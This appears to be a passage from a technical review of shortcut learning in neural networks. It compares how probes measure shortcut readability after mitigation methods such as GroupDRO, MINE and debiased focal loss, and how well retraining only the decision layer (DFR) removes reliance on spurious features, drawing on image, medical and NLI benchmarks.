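Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a cheaper link between readability and use. One linear probe predicts the label and another predicts the shortcut. Entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

|w_label · w_shortcut| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_shortcut‖)

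It is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. Singh hypothesizes that a readable shortcut does harm when the two directions align.

Singh trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three shortcuts. In film reviews, either the negative examples were in capitals or a speaker's name at the start ("Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2") matched the sentiment. In MultiNLI, the shortcut was the share of words the two sentences had in common. A training penalty discouraged entanglement. The table shows percentage accuracy on data without the shortcut's correlation, when the shortcut held in 99% of the training examples. The gap is how much better the standard model did on data where the shortcut always worked.

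| Shortcut | Model | Gap, standard training | Standard training | With penalty | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 30.2 | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 37.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Speaker | Llama | 14.0 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Speaker | Gemma | 11.5 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15.0 | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 13.0 | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

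For capitals, the penalty cut final entanglement from 0.28 to 0.07 on Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 on Gemma. For the speaker's name, entanglement was already below 0.01 and the penalty did not help, even though a probe could read the shortcut almost perfectly. Singh concludes that entanglement shows when mitigation is worthwhile.

The speaker results do not support that conclusion well. The speaker's name showed almost no entanglement, yet it still opened a 14.0-point gap on Llama, nearly as large as the 15.0-point gap for word overlap, and JTT improved accuracy by 2.1 points. Low entanglement therefore predicted that this particular penalty would fail, but it did not show that the shortcut was harmless. Singh's plots of the deeper layers during training also show entanglement of roughly 0.08 to 0.15 for the speaker's name, about the same as for word overlap, where the penalty helped.

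The results need replication for two other reasons. The probes for the film reviews had only 100 examples and over a thousand features, which means many directions would fit the examples equally well. The penalty's gain is also exactly 10.0 points in all four successful comparisons, an odd coincidence for separately trained models.

The measure also leaves out the decision layer. In the example with features (c, s), probes trained on balanced data would give the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so entanglement is zero whether the decision layer's weights are (1, 2), (2, 1) or (2, 0). The cosine between the shortcut's direction and those weights would distinguish the three classifiers. It is 0.89 for (1, 2), where the shortcut dominates, 0.45 for (2, 1), where the shortcut is suppressed, and 0 for (2, 0), where the shortcut is decoupled.

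## What probes find after mitigation

In most of the image classifiers that researchers probed after mitigation, the shortcut attribute was as readable as before. In several language models, it became more readable. In a benchmark of small medical classifiers, a few methods made it almost unreadable.

### The attribute stays as readable as before

Lu and Ji probed the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 on three data sets. The table shows their probes' accuracy (%) in predicting the attribute within each class. The figures after mitigation are averages over seven methods: GroupDRO, DFR, JTT and the four adapted unlearning methods.

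| | Linear probe, standard training | Linear probe, after mitigation | Nearest centre, standard training | Nearest centre, after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.0 | 84.6 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| CelebA (gender) | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| SpuCoDogs (indoors or outdoors) | 95.1 | 95.2 | 94.1 | 93.2 |

For the linear probe, the standard deviation across the seven methods is at most 0.8 points. No value in a set of seven can lie more than √6 standard deviations from the mean, so every method is within about two points of the average. Even the four unlearning methods, which are trained to make the attribute unpredictable within each class, therefore hardly changed how well a linear probe could predict it.

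The absolute figures are harder to interpret because Lu and Ji do not report the accuracy of guessing. On Waterbirds, always guessing the more common background within each class would be right 95% of the time on the training mix, but only 50% on a balanced set. The nearest-centre probe beats the linear probe on Waterbirds even though its boundary is linear too, so a better-fitted linear probe could probably have detected the background more accurately. Neither problem much affects the comparison before and after mitigation, as long as the probing data were the same.

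*BiasFlow* also found that probe accuracy changed little with a ResNet-18 on CelebA. A linear probe for gender, trained on all portraits together, was right 93.2% of the time after the network's standard training and between 90.6% and 93.4% of the time after each of five mitigation methods.

In these experiments, how well a probe could decode the shortcut from a model's representation was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. The seven methods in Lu and Ji have nearly identical probe results on Waterbirds, but their worst-group accuracy ranges from 20.6% to 81.3%. DFR, which scored 81.3%, reuses the encoder from standard training unchanged, so a probe on the encoder must give the same result before and after DFR. An unchanged probe result therefore shows only that the method did not delete the shortcut information from the representation.

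### The attribute becomes more readable

The evidence for an increase comes from BERT and RoBERTa, language models from the late 2010s that are tiny by current standards, so it is best read as a historical result about how those models responded to particular training methods.

Mendelson and Belinkov used three data sets of sentence pairs. SNLI has about 570,000 pairs and MultiNLI about 430,000, and the task in both is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. FEVER has about 180,000 claims, each with a passage that may support or refute it. The study probed for three shortcuts:

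- Overlap: every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, which tends to go with implication.
- Subsequence: the second sentence appears in the first as an unbroken run of words, which also tends to go with implication.
- Negation: the second sentence, or the claim, contains a word such as "never", which tends to go with contradiction or refutation.

HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but often does not imply it. For example, "The judge was praised by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge praised the lawyer." Such pairs are conflicting examples, and Mendelson and Belinkov measured accuracy only on these.

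All the mitigation methods they tested rely on a second, weak model that learns the shortcut. It sees only features such as word overlap, or is too small to learn much else, or trains on only a few hundred or thousand examples. Its predictions then change the training of the main model in one of three ways:

- Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p_b = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01 and one with p_b = 0.2 gets 0.64.
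- Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. Where the weak model is already confident and right, the main model has little left to gain.
- Confidence regularisation trains the main model to imitate a teacher, after lowering the teacher's confidence on examples that the weak model finds easy.

The table gives results on MultiNLI. Higher compression means that a probe can extract the shortcut more easily.

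| Training | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS accuracy | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Focal loss, small weak model | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
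| Product of experts, small weak model | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |

Every method raised accuracy on the conflicting pairs but also made the shortcut easier for probes to detect. Probe accuracy for overlap was already high, so it changed less than compression did, rising from 88.8% to between 90.9% and 93.6%. The HANS scores are noisy. After standard training, accuracy on the overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 18.8 points across five runs.

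The best evidence that mitigation itself causes the increase comes from an experiment in which Mendelson and Belinkov kept the method fixed and raised γ from 1 to 4. Raising γ shifts more weight to examples that the weak model gets wrong. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequence. To check whether mitigation makes all properties easier to extract, they also probed for nine grammatical and surface properties, such as tense and sentence length. Compression barely changed for most of these. For tense, it was 2.38 after standard training and averaged 2.52 after mitigation.

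Their broader claim, that the more successful a method is, the more readable the shortcut becomes, has weaker support. Across methods, the correlation between gains in accuracy and compression was positive in six of seven combinations of shortcut and data set (0.29 to 0.76), but it was −0.26 for negation on MultiNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is individually significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS while the overlap shortcut became slightly less readable.

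Accuracy on the conflicting pairs rose, so the models relied on the shortcut less, despite these probe results. A model may have to recognise overlap to treat those pairs differently, which could explain the results, but the study did not test this.

### Later work on language models

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probes with the same procedure and added a method of their own that works on the features. It pulls together the features of examples that share a label but differ in the shortcut, and pushes apart the features of examples that share the shortcut but differ in label. Their results on MultiNLI for the overlap shortcut were:

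| Training | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on all of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.29 | 88.8% | 61.2% |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 90.4% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 93.3% | 64.9% |
| Their feature-level method | 2.79 | 85.4% | 68.3% |

The three older methods again made the shortcut more readable, and compression rose on SNLI and FEVER too. The feature-level method made the shortcut less readable and also did best on HANS, so better accuracy does not require a more readable shortcut. Readability does not track success among the older methods either, since confidence regularisation raised compression most and accuracy least. The feature-level method is still far from deleting the shortcut, as its probe accuracy of 85.4% is only 3.4 points below that of standard training.

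Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied a social attribute, gender. They trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model classified women correctly than men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the errors follow occupational stereotypes.

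All three methods change the training data and leave the loss unchanged. Oversampling repeats biographies, and subsampling discards them, until women and men are equally common in each occupation. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" or "husband". After training, the encoder was frozen and the decision layer was refitted on the original, unbalanced data.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation with stereotype | Correlation after refitting |
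|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Oversampling doubled compression and scrubbing more than halved it, so mitigation can raise or lower readability. The increase from oversampling is relative to ordinary training, though. Compression was 10.12 in the pretrained model, before it saw the task. Ordinary training removed much of that gender information, and training on oversampled data removed less. In the BERT experiments on overlap, by contrast, ordinary training added to the overlap information already present after pretraining.

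Subsampling gave by far the lowest correlation with the stereotype, but refitting the decision layer removed most of the improvement, so much of it was in that layer. Orgad and colleagues confirmed that training the decision layer alone can lower the correlation. When they trained only that layer on the subsampled data and left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged, the correlation was 0.15.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that high compression is a warning sign of superficial mitigation. The table supports this only in part. After refitting, the scrubbed and subsampled models have almost the same correlation, 0.71 and 0.70, although gender is twice as compressible in the subsampled one. Across all their occupation models, compression explained 5% of the variation in the total gap between women and men before refitting and 45% afterwards. Compression was therefore a poor predictor of the current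 classifier's gap and a somewhat better predictor of the gap with a new decision layer.

The link was much closer in their second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Adding copies of the training texts with male terms replaced by female ones cut compression from 1.98 to 1.50. It also cut the performance gap between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and those that go against them from 6.6 points to 2.3. After refitting, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model trained on the original texts, so a good part of the improvement seems to have been in the features.

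### The attribute nearly disappears

Müller and Berens compared ten ways of training a classifier, and in several of them a probe could barely do better than guessing. They used three data sets:

- Handwritten digits: the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut is the thickness of the strokes.
- Chest X-rays: the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is the patient's sex.
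- Retinal scans: the task is to detect drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut is an artificial noise pattern.

In each training set, 95% of the images were aligned, and the two labels were about equally common, as were the two attribute values. The encoder compressed each image into four numbers. Two of them, z₁, fed the decision layer for the task, and the other two, z₂, fed a second decision layer that predicted the attribute. The baseline also had this split, so it differs slightly from standard training. Only adversarial training used a single shared vector for both predictions.

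Three methods penalised dependence between z₁ and z₂. Distance correlation is high when images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains an extra network T to distinguish real pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same image, from shuffled pairs. The mutual information is at least

E[T over real pairs] − log E[e^T over shuffled pairs]

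so T is trained to make this quantity as large as possible and the encoder to make it small. The third penalty was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Rebalancing repeats images from the rare groups, and Müller and Berens tried it both alone and with each of the other methods.

They tested every classifier on images with the correlation reversed, so that 95% were conflicting. They also trained a nearest-neighbour probe to predict the attribute from z₁ and measured its accuracy on balanced data, where guessing gets 50%. Each cell below gives the classifier's AUROC on the reversed data, then the probe's accuracy, both in percent.

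| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88 / 80 | 46 / 85 | 74 / 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 | 84 / 67 | 90 / 80 |
| Adversarial | 96 / 59 | 64 / 69 | 93 / 76 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 / 55 | 72 / 61 | 92 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64 | 49 / 76 | 88 / 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 / 52 | 85 / 54 | 98 / 55 |
| MINE | 98 / 48 | 85 / 52 | 97 / 53 |
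| MINE + rebalancing | 97 / 52 | 84 / 50 | 97 / 54 |
| MMD | 91 / 72 | 49 / 82 | 82 / 88 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 / 98 | 77 / 60 | 93 / 96 |

On the chest X-rays, the baseline scored 79 on both the ordinary test set and the balanced data, but 46 on the reversed data, which is worse than guessing. Rebalancing and MINE raised the reversed-data score to 84 and 85, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 points across five training runs, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two methods. However, a probe could predict the patient's sex from z₁ 67% of the time after rebalancing, compared with 52% after MINE.

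The contrast on the digits is even sharper for MMD with rebalancing, which scored 97 on the reversed data even though the probe read stroke thickness from z₁ 98% of the time, more often than in the baseline. This fits MMD's weakness as a penalty, since it can be close to zero even when z₁ and z₂ hold the same information. On the retinal scans, the probe also read the disease from z₂ 80% of the time, although z₂ is not meant to encode it. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, and leave the cause for further study.

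Lower readability usually went with better accuracy on reversed data, but the strength of the relationship varied by data set. Over the ten rows, the correlation between readability and this accuracy is −0.92 for the chest X-rays, −0.64 for the retinal scans and −0.31 for the digits.

If a probe can barely recover an attribute from z₁, that is evidence that the classifier relies on it little, because the decision layer for the task receives only z₁. If z₁ contains no information about the patient's sex beyond what the diagnosis itself provides, no set of weights can make the answer depend on it. This argument assumes that the probe detects whatever information is present, but a nearest-neighbour probe is unlikely to miss much with only two numbers per image. A probe result such as 67% doesn't support the same argument, since the decision layer may or may not use the remaining information.

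Even so, the dependence penalties moved information about sex within the network rather than deleting it. The probe could still predict sex from z₂ with 86% to 90% accuracy after MINE or after distance correlation with rebalancing. Both z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of the same larger vector inside the ResNet-18, so that vector must also contain information about sex. Anyone who reused the encoder and fitted a new decision layer to that vector could bring the shortcut back.

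Strong mitigation also required more computing time. On the digits, MINE took 501 minutes to converge, compared with one minute for rebalancing and three for distance correlation with rebalancing. The benefit of mitigation depended on how strong the shortcut was. On the digits, no method helped much until at least 85% of the training images with the shortcut's attribute value carried the matching label. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points.

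### Which explanations have been tested

The training objective has the best support as an explanation for the different outcomes, because several studies changed it while keeping the network and the data the same. Müller and Berens did so, and so did Lyu and colleagues. *BiasFlow* provides the cleanest test on a standard image benchmark. It adds a penalty to existing methods:

(1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖² / d

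Here μ(c, a) is the average feature vector of the images with class c and attribute value a, C is the number of classes and d is the number of features. The penalty pulls the averages for men and women together within each hair colour. The table shows how often a linear probe then predicted gender correctly on CelebA. Learning from Failure and DebiAN train a second network to find the bias and use it to reweight the examples.

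| Method | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.2% | 80.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 90.6% | 61.4% |
| JTT | 93.4% | 86.6% |
| DFR | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| DebiAN | 92.8% | 65.2% |
| GroupDRO | 92.5% | 72.2% |

In Lu and Ji's CelebA training counts, 58% of the portraits show women, so always answering "woman" would be right about 58% of the time. The 61.4% result is close to that, and the others are clearly higher. One reason may be that the penalty depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature cuts the penalty to a quarter without making gender any harder to predict. JTT kept the most gender information, but it also had a penalty weight of 1 instead of 20.

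The penalty was not very selective. With Learning from Failure, a probe's accuracy at detecting lipstick fell from 87.6% to 58.0%. With DebiAN, accuracy at detecting an open mouth, which has little to do with gender, fell from 74.3% to 61.2%.

An objective aimed at the features is not enough to make the shortcut harder for probes to read from them. Lu and Ji's adapted unlearning methods used such an objective and left readability unchanged. Their training may have been too short or their penalty too weak, but nobody has tested either explanation.

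The number of features is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies isolated its effect. Two numbers per image leave little room for anything besides the label. On the digits and medical images, distance correlation with rebalancing squeezed z₁ almost onto a line, so it was effectively a single number. A vector of 2,048 numbers has far more room to store the same attribute many times over. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) illustrates this with a method that replaces the features carrying the most information about race, gender or age in models trained on images and text. Linear probes lost less than 1% of their accuracy, and replacing even 100 of the 512 features barely changed it.

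That makes MINE's success weak evidence for what it would do in a ResNet-50 of the usual size. *BiasFlow* shows that readability can fall a long way in a vector of ordinary size, but not to the level MINE reached. Müller and Berens recommend repeating their benchmark with more features.

Pretraining could also affect the outcome. Lu and Ji started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, where recognising backgrounds is useful, while the medical networks started from random weights. Pretrained BERT and RoBERTa also encoded the attribute before any training on the task. But no study here ran the same mitigation with and without pretraining, so its effect is unknown.

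Lu and Ji found little change with either a linear or a nearest-centre probe, so the choice of probe doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in results. But they report only accuracy, and the BERT studies found larger changes in compression. An attribute could have become easier or harder to extract from the image networks without much change in the probe's accuracy.

The type of shortcut may also explain the different results. Orgad and colleagues point out that they studied social bias, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov studied accidental patterns in how people had written the sentence pairs, but they leave open why mitigation affects the two differently. Comparing the studies cannot show whether the shortcut type is responsible, because one study changed the training data and the other changed the loss.

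## Retraining only the decision layer

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from frozen features. Training one to predict the label instead shows how well the features represent the core. If a network does badly on water birds in forests, but a new decision layer on the same features does well on them, the encoder must already have learned to recognise the birds, and the old decision layer's weights caused the errors.

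A poor result is harder to interpret. The encoder may have learned too little about the birds, or the features may mix bird and background in a way no weighted sum can undo. The new layer may also have been trained on too few images.

### The steps of deep feature reweighting

DFR, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this procedure as a mitigation method:

1. Train the whole network by standard training, without group labels.
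2. Discard the decision layer and compute the features of held-out images that have group labels, normally the validation set.
3. Keep every image in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different samples and average the weights.

With two classes, the regression minimises

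(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))) + λ‖w‖₁

where y is +1 or −1, h is an image's feature vector, w and b are the new weights and offset, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The last term sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because a ResNet-50 has more features than the balanced set has images. Its strength λ is the only setting to tune.

The table shows the original results in percent. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group such as women or Muslims. The averages weight the groups by their share of the training data.

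| | Standard training, worst group | DFR, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group | Standard training, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

DFR roughly matched GroupDRO with far fewer group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in how networks weight their features, not in the features themselves.

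Because the encoder stays the same, a probe gives the same result before and after DFR, which can at best decouple the shortcut.

### Comparing the features of other methods

If GroupDRO learns better features than standard training, it should keep its lead when both networks get a new decision layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. After DFR retrained the decision layer, it was 91.1% with standard training and 90.0% with GroupDRO. Across six image and text data sets, no method they tested beat standard training by more than one or two points after DFR.

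GroupDRO trains every layer, but its advantage was mostly in the last one. This fits Lu and Ji's finding that a probe can predict the attribute about as well after GroupDRO as before. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest afterward.

These scores measure how well the network's features represent the core attribute, but the same features can also represent the shortcut well. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted the last layer to predict the background of Waterbirds images instead of the bird, worst-group accuracy was 91.4%.

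Waterbirds is also a poor test of what a network learns from data with a shortcut. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new decision layer and no encoder training on Waterbirds. Training the encoder on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, scored 94.0% without encoder training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. DFR's success on Waterbirds is therefore partly evidence that the network had already learned about birds during pretraining.

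### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

*Peel, Don't Whack* compared retraining the whole network on edited images with retraining only the decision layer on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| | Standard training | Decision layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks, pretrained ResNet-50 | 66.5 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| Cats and dogs with four shortcuts, ResNet-18 from scratch | 0.0 | 19.0 | 71.3 |

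A new decision layer achieved 92% of the improvement on the birds. The study calls the bird result largely a readout failure, meaning the network had the right information but weighted it badly. It calls the result on cats and dogs a representation failure, because the network had never learned to represent the animals.

The training data partly explain this. Each shortcut independently matched the label 95% of the time, so at least three of the four were correct in 98.6% of images. The network could therefore classify nearly all the images correctly without learning to tell cats from dogs. The bird network, by contrast, had learned about birds from ImageNet before it was trained on images with shortcuts.

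On the cats and dogs, DFR did better than retraining with the edited images, at 43.6%, but random guessing would get about 50% in every group. Both new decision layers must still have been relying on the shortcuts. If the features contain little information about the animal, even a small remaining weight on a shortcut can determine the prediction.

The two experiments also differ in their networks, images and number of shortcuts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues tested that effect by training the same ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights and from random weights. After DFR, the randomly initialized network did much worse than the pretrained one on Waterbirds but only somewhat worse on CelebA.

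A network trained from scratch can still learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures whose top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the data set. When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three data sets. A new decision layer could still predict the core feature well in the first two, but not in the cars and trucks. When the shortcut matched 99% of the time, a new layer could predict the core feature in all three almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. The difficulty of the core feature seems to matter as well as pretraining, and cats and dogs are hard to tell apart even without shortcuts.

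Retraining only the decision layer of a pretrained network is not always enough to remove its reliance on a shortcut. When an image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the decision layer on images with the original textures removed. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

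### Which layers create the shortcut

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* measures how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. It starts with a clean data set, in which the background or other attribute does not predict the label. It then makes a skewed copy by changing nearly all the images so that the attribute matches the label. For Waterbirds, it replaces the backgrounds.

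The study divides each network into six blocks, the last of which is the decision layer. It trains two networks side by side, one on clean data and one on skewed data, and makes them share some of their blocks. The shared blocks learn from only one of the two data sets, and the other blocks adapt to them throughout training. If E is the error rate on clean test images, the first i blocks contribute in two ways:

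encoding = E(all skewed) − E(first i clean, rest skewed)

forgetting = E(first i skewed, rest clean) − E(all clean)

Encoding is the error avoided by training the early blocks on clean data. Forgetting is the extra error that remains when only the later blocks get clean data. The study divides both by the total increase in error, E(all skewed) − E(all clean), and calculates how much each additional block adds. The results for a pretrained ResNet-18, in percent, were:

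| Block | Waterbirds, encoding | Waterbirds, forgetting | CelebA, encoding | CelebA, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 1.1 | −3.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 2.5 | 23.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 64.5 | 15.9 |
| Decision layer | 0.4 | 67.0 | 6.2 | 80.2 |

The bottom row is relevant to decision-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, the skewed data raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training only the decision layer on clean data would have avoided 67% of that increase, leaving about five percentage points that come from the encoder. Across all three data sets and four types of network, the decision layer accounted for 67% to 88% of what the study calls forgetting. Most of this forgetting therefore occurs because the decision layer fails to use the core feature, which the encoder still represents.

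The encoding column suggests that more of the error comes from the encoder. When the encoder was trained on clean data, training the decision layer on skewed data added almost no error on Waterbirds. The biased weights increased error substantially only when the encoder had also been trained on skewed data. Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that the weights are at fault is incomplete. Correcting the decision layer removes most of the added error, but training the encoder on clean data would have prevented nearly all of it.

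Where the encoding happens depends on the shortcut and the network. For a watermark in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the second and third blocks of a small vision transformer did 80% of the encoding. For gender in CelebA, the block just before the decision layer did about 60% in all four networks. The study therefore recommends deciding for each data set and type of network which layers to retrain.

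### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Even a decision layer fitted to balanced groups can use the shortcut. Suppose the two features are c + 0.5s and s, where c is the core signal and s is the shortcut, each +1 or −1. Weights of (1, −0.5) would cancel the shortcut. But if the penalty in DFR limits the total absolute weight to 1, the weights with the lowest loss on balanced groups are (1, 0), which give a score of c + 0.5s. The classifier gets every group right but still relies partly on the shortcut. If s became three times as strong, the classifier would get every example where c and s disagree wrong.

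In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert looked for this problem in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant pictures to create the missing group for retraining and testing. They used the same data with a smaller network in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025). The table shows the percentage of each group that the networks classified correctly.

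| | 2023, standard training | 2023, DFR | 2025, standard training | 2025, balanced decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 | 92 | 81 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 | 99 | 99 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 | 57 | 75 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 | 37 | 51 |

In 2023, DFR raised accuracy by 21 points on the group that had been worst. Worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points, to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group.

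The 2023 accuracies do not show that the classifier still relied on the original shortcut after DFR. If it still treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have missed more malignant lesions when a patch was present, but it missed fewer. The decision layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

The study relies instead on heatmaps of the image regions that activate individual features. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, including those of features that responded mainly to the patch. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. Subtracting another feature cannot fix this, because when a patch is present, these features no longer contain the information about the lesion. Le and colleagues caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

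The 2025 accuracies are stronger evidence. A pasted patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 20 points before retraining, from 57% to 37%, and by 24 points afterwards, from 75% to 51%. The new decision layer recognised more malignant lesions, but the patch affected it at least as much as before. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of a group-balanced set, so much of the gain may have come from predicting "malignant" more often.

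Le and colleagues also scored each feature by the share of its heatmap that fell on the patch. They removed the features with scores above 0.7 and refitted the decision layer. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 51% to 56%, but the patch still lowered accuracy by 21 points. The remaining features evidently still carried information about the patch.

### Group balance and small retraining sets

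Some researchers reported gains from retraining the decision layer on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that fresh images were enough. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report evidence against their first explanation for these gains. They had suspected that a network's training features collapse onto the class averages, which the common groups dominate. The features of fresh images would stay spread out, letting a new decision layer find a boundary with a wider margin. But the training features had not collapsed even after three times the usual training, and the new layer approached the widest-margin boundary extremely slowly.

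They then varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the retraining set. To make the comparison fair, they also included the retraining images in the data for standard training. Retraining the decision layer generally helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so perfect balance is not always best.

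The apparent exceptions had improved the balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out image in proportion to β e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label and β corrects for class size. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Images whose shortcut conflicts with their label tend to have a low p, so the method gives them more weight without using group labels.

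Balancing the classes can also help balance the groups. In CelebA, blond men make up about 1% of the images. Giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises blond men's share to about 3%, although most blond people are still women. Zhang (2025) reports in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* that when the whole network was trained, repeating or upweighting examples of the rarer class made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, probably because the network overfitted to the rare group within that class. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced decision layer could repair much of this damage, since it has far fewer weights to overfit with.

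A small retraining set creates a further difficulty. The usual way to correct for a rare class is to multiply its loss by the ratio of the class frequencies. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this weight is too small when the number of features d is not negligible compared with the number of images n. If the rare class has frequency π₊ and the common class π₋, their formula for the weight that gives both classes the same error rate simplifies to

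ρ = (2π₋ − δ) / (2π₊ − δ), with δ = d/n

For a class that makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4. With five images per feature (δ = 0.2), the weight that equalises the errors is 1.4/0.2 = 7. With fewer than 2.5 images per feature, no weight can equalise them.

The derivation assumes squared loss and a spherical Gaussian distribution of features within each class. Real features are largely redundant, so Stromberg and colleagues count only the directions that hold 99% of the variance, which left three directions for a hair-texture task on CelebA. With 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight greatly reduced the error of the worse class. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost equal but neither was the best, so the correction does not account for everything that affects the balance between classes.

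The theory also predicts that weighting works better than discarding images from the common class. In the example with δ = 0.2 and class centres four standard deviations apart, weighting gives an error rate of 5.5% in both classes and discarding gives 9.1%. DFR discards images to balance its groups, which Kirichenko and colleagues consider essential to its success. The theory does not show whether weighting would be better for DFR, because its model contains no shortcut.

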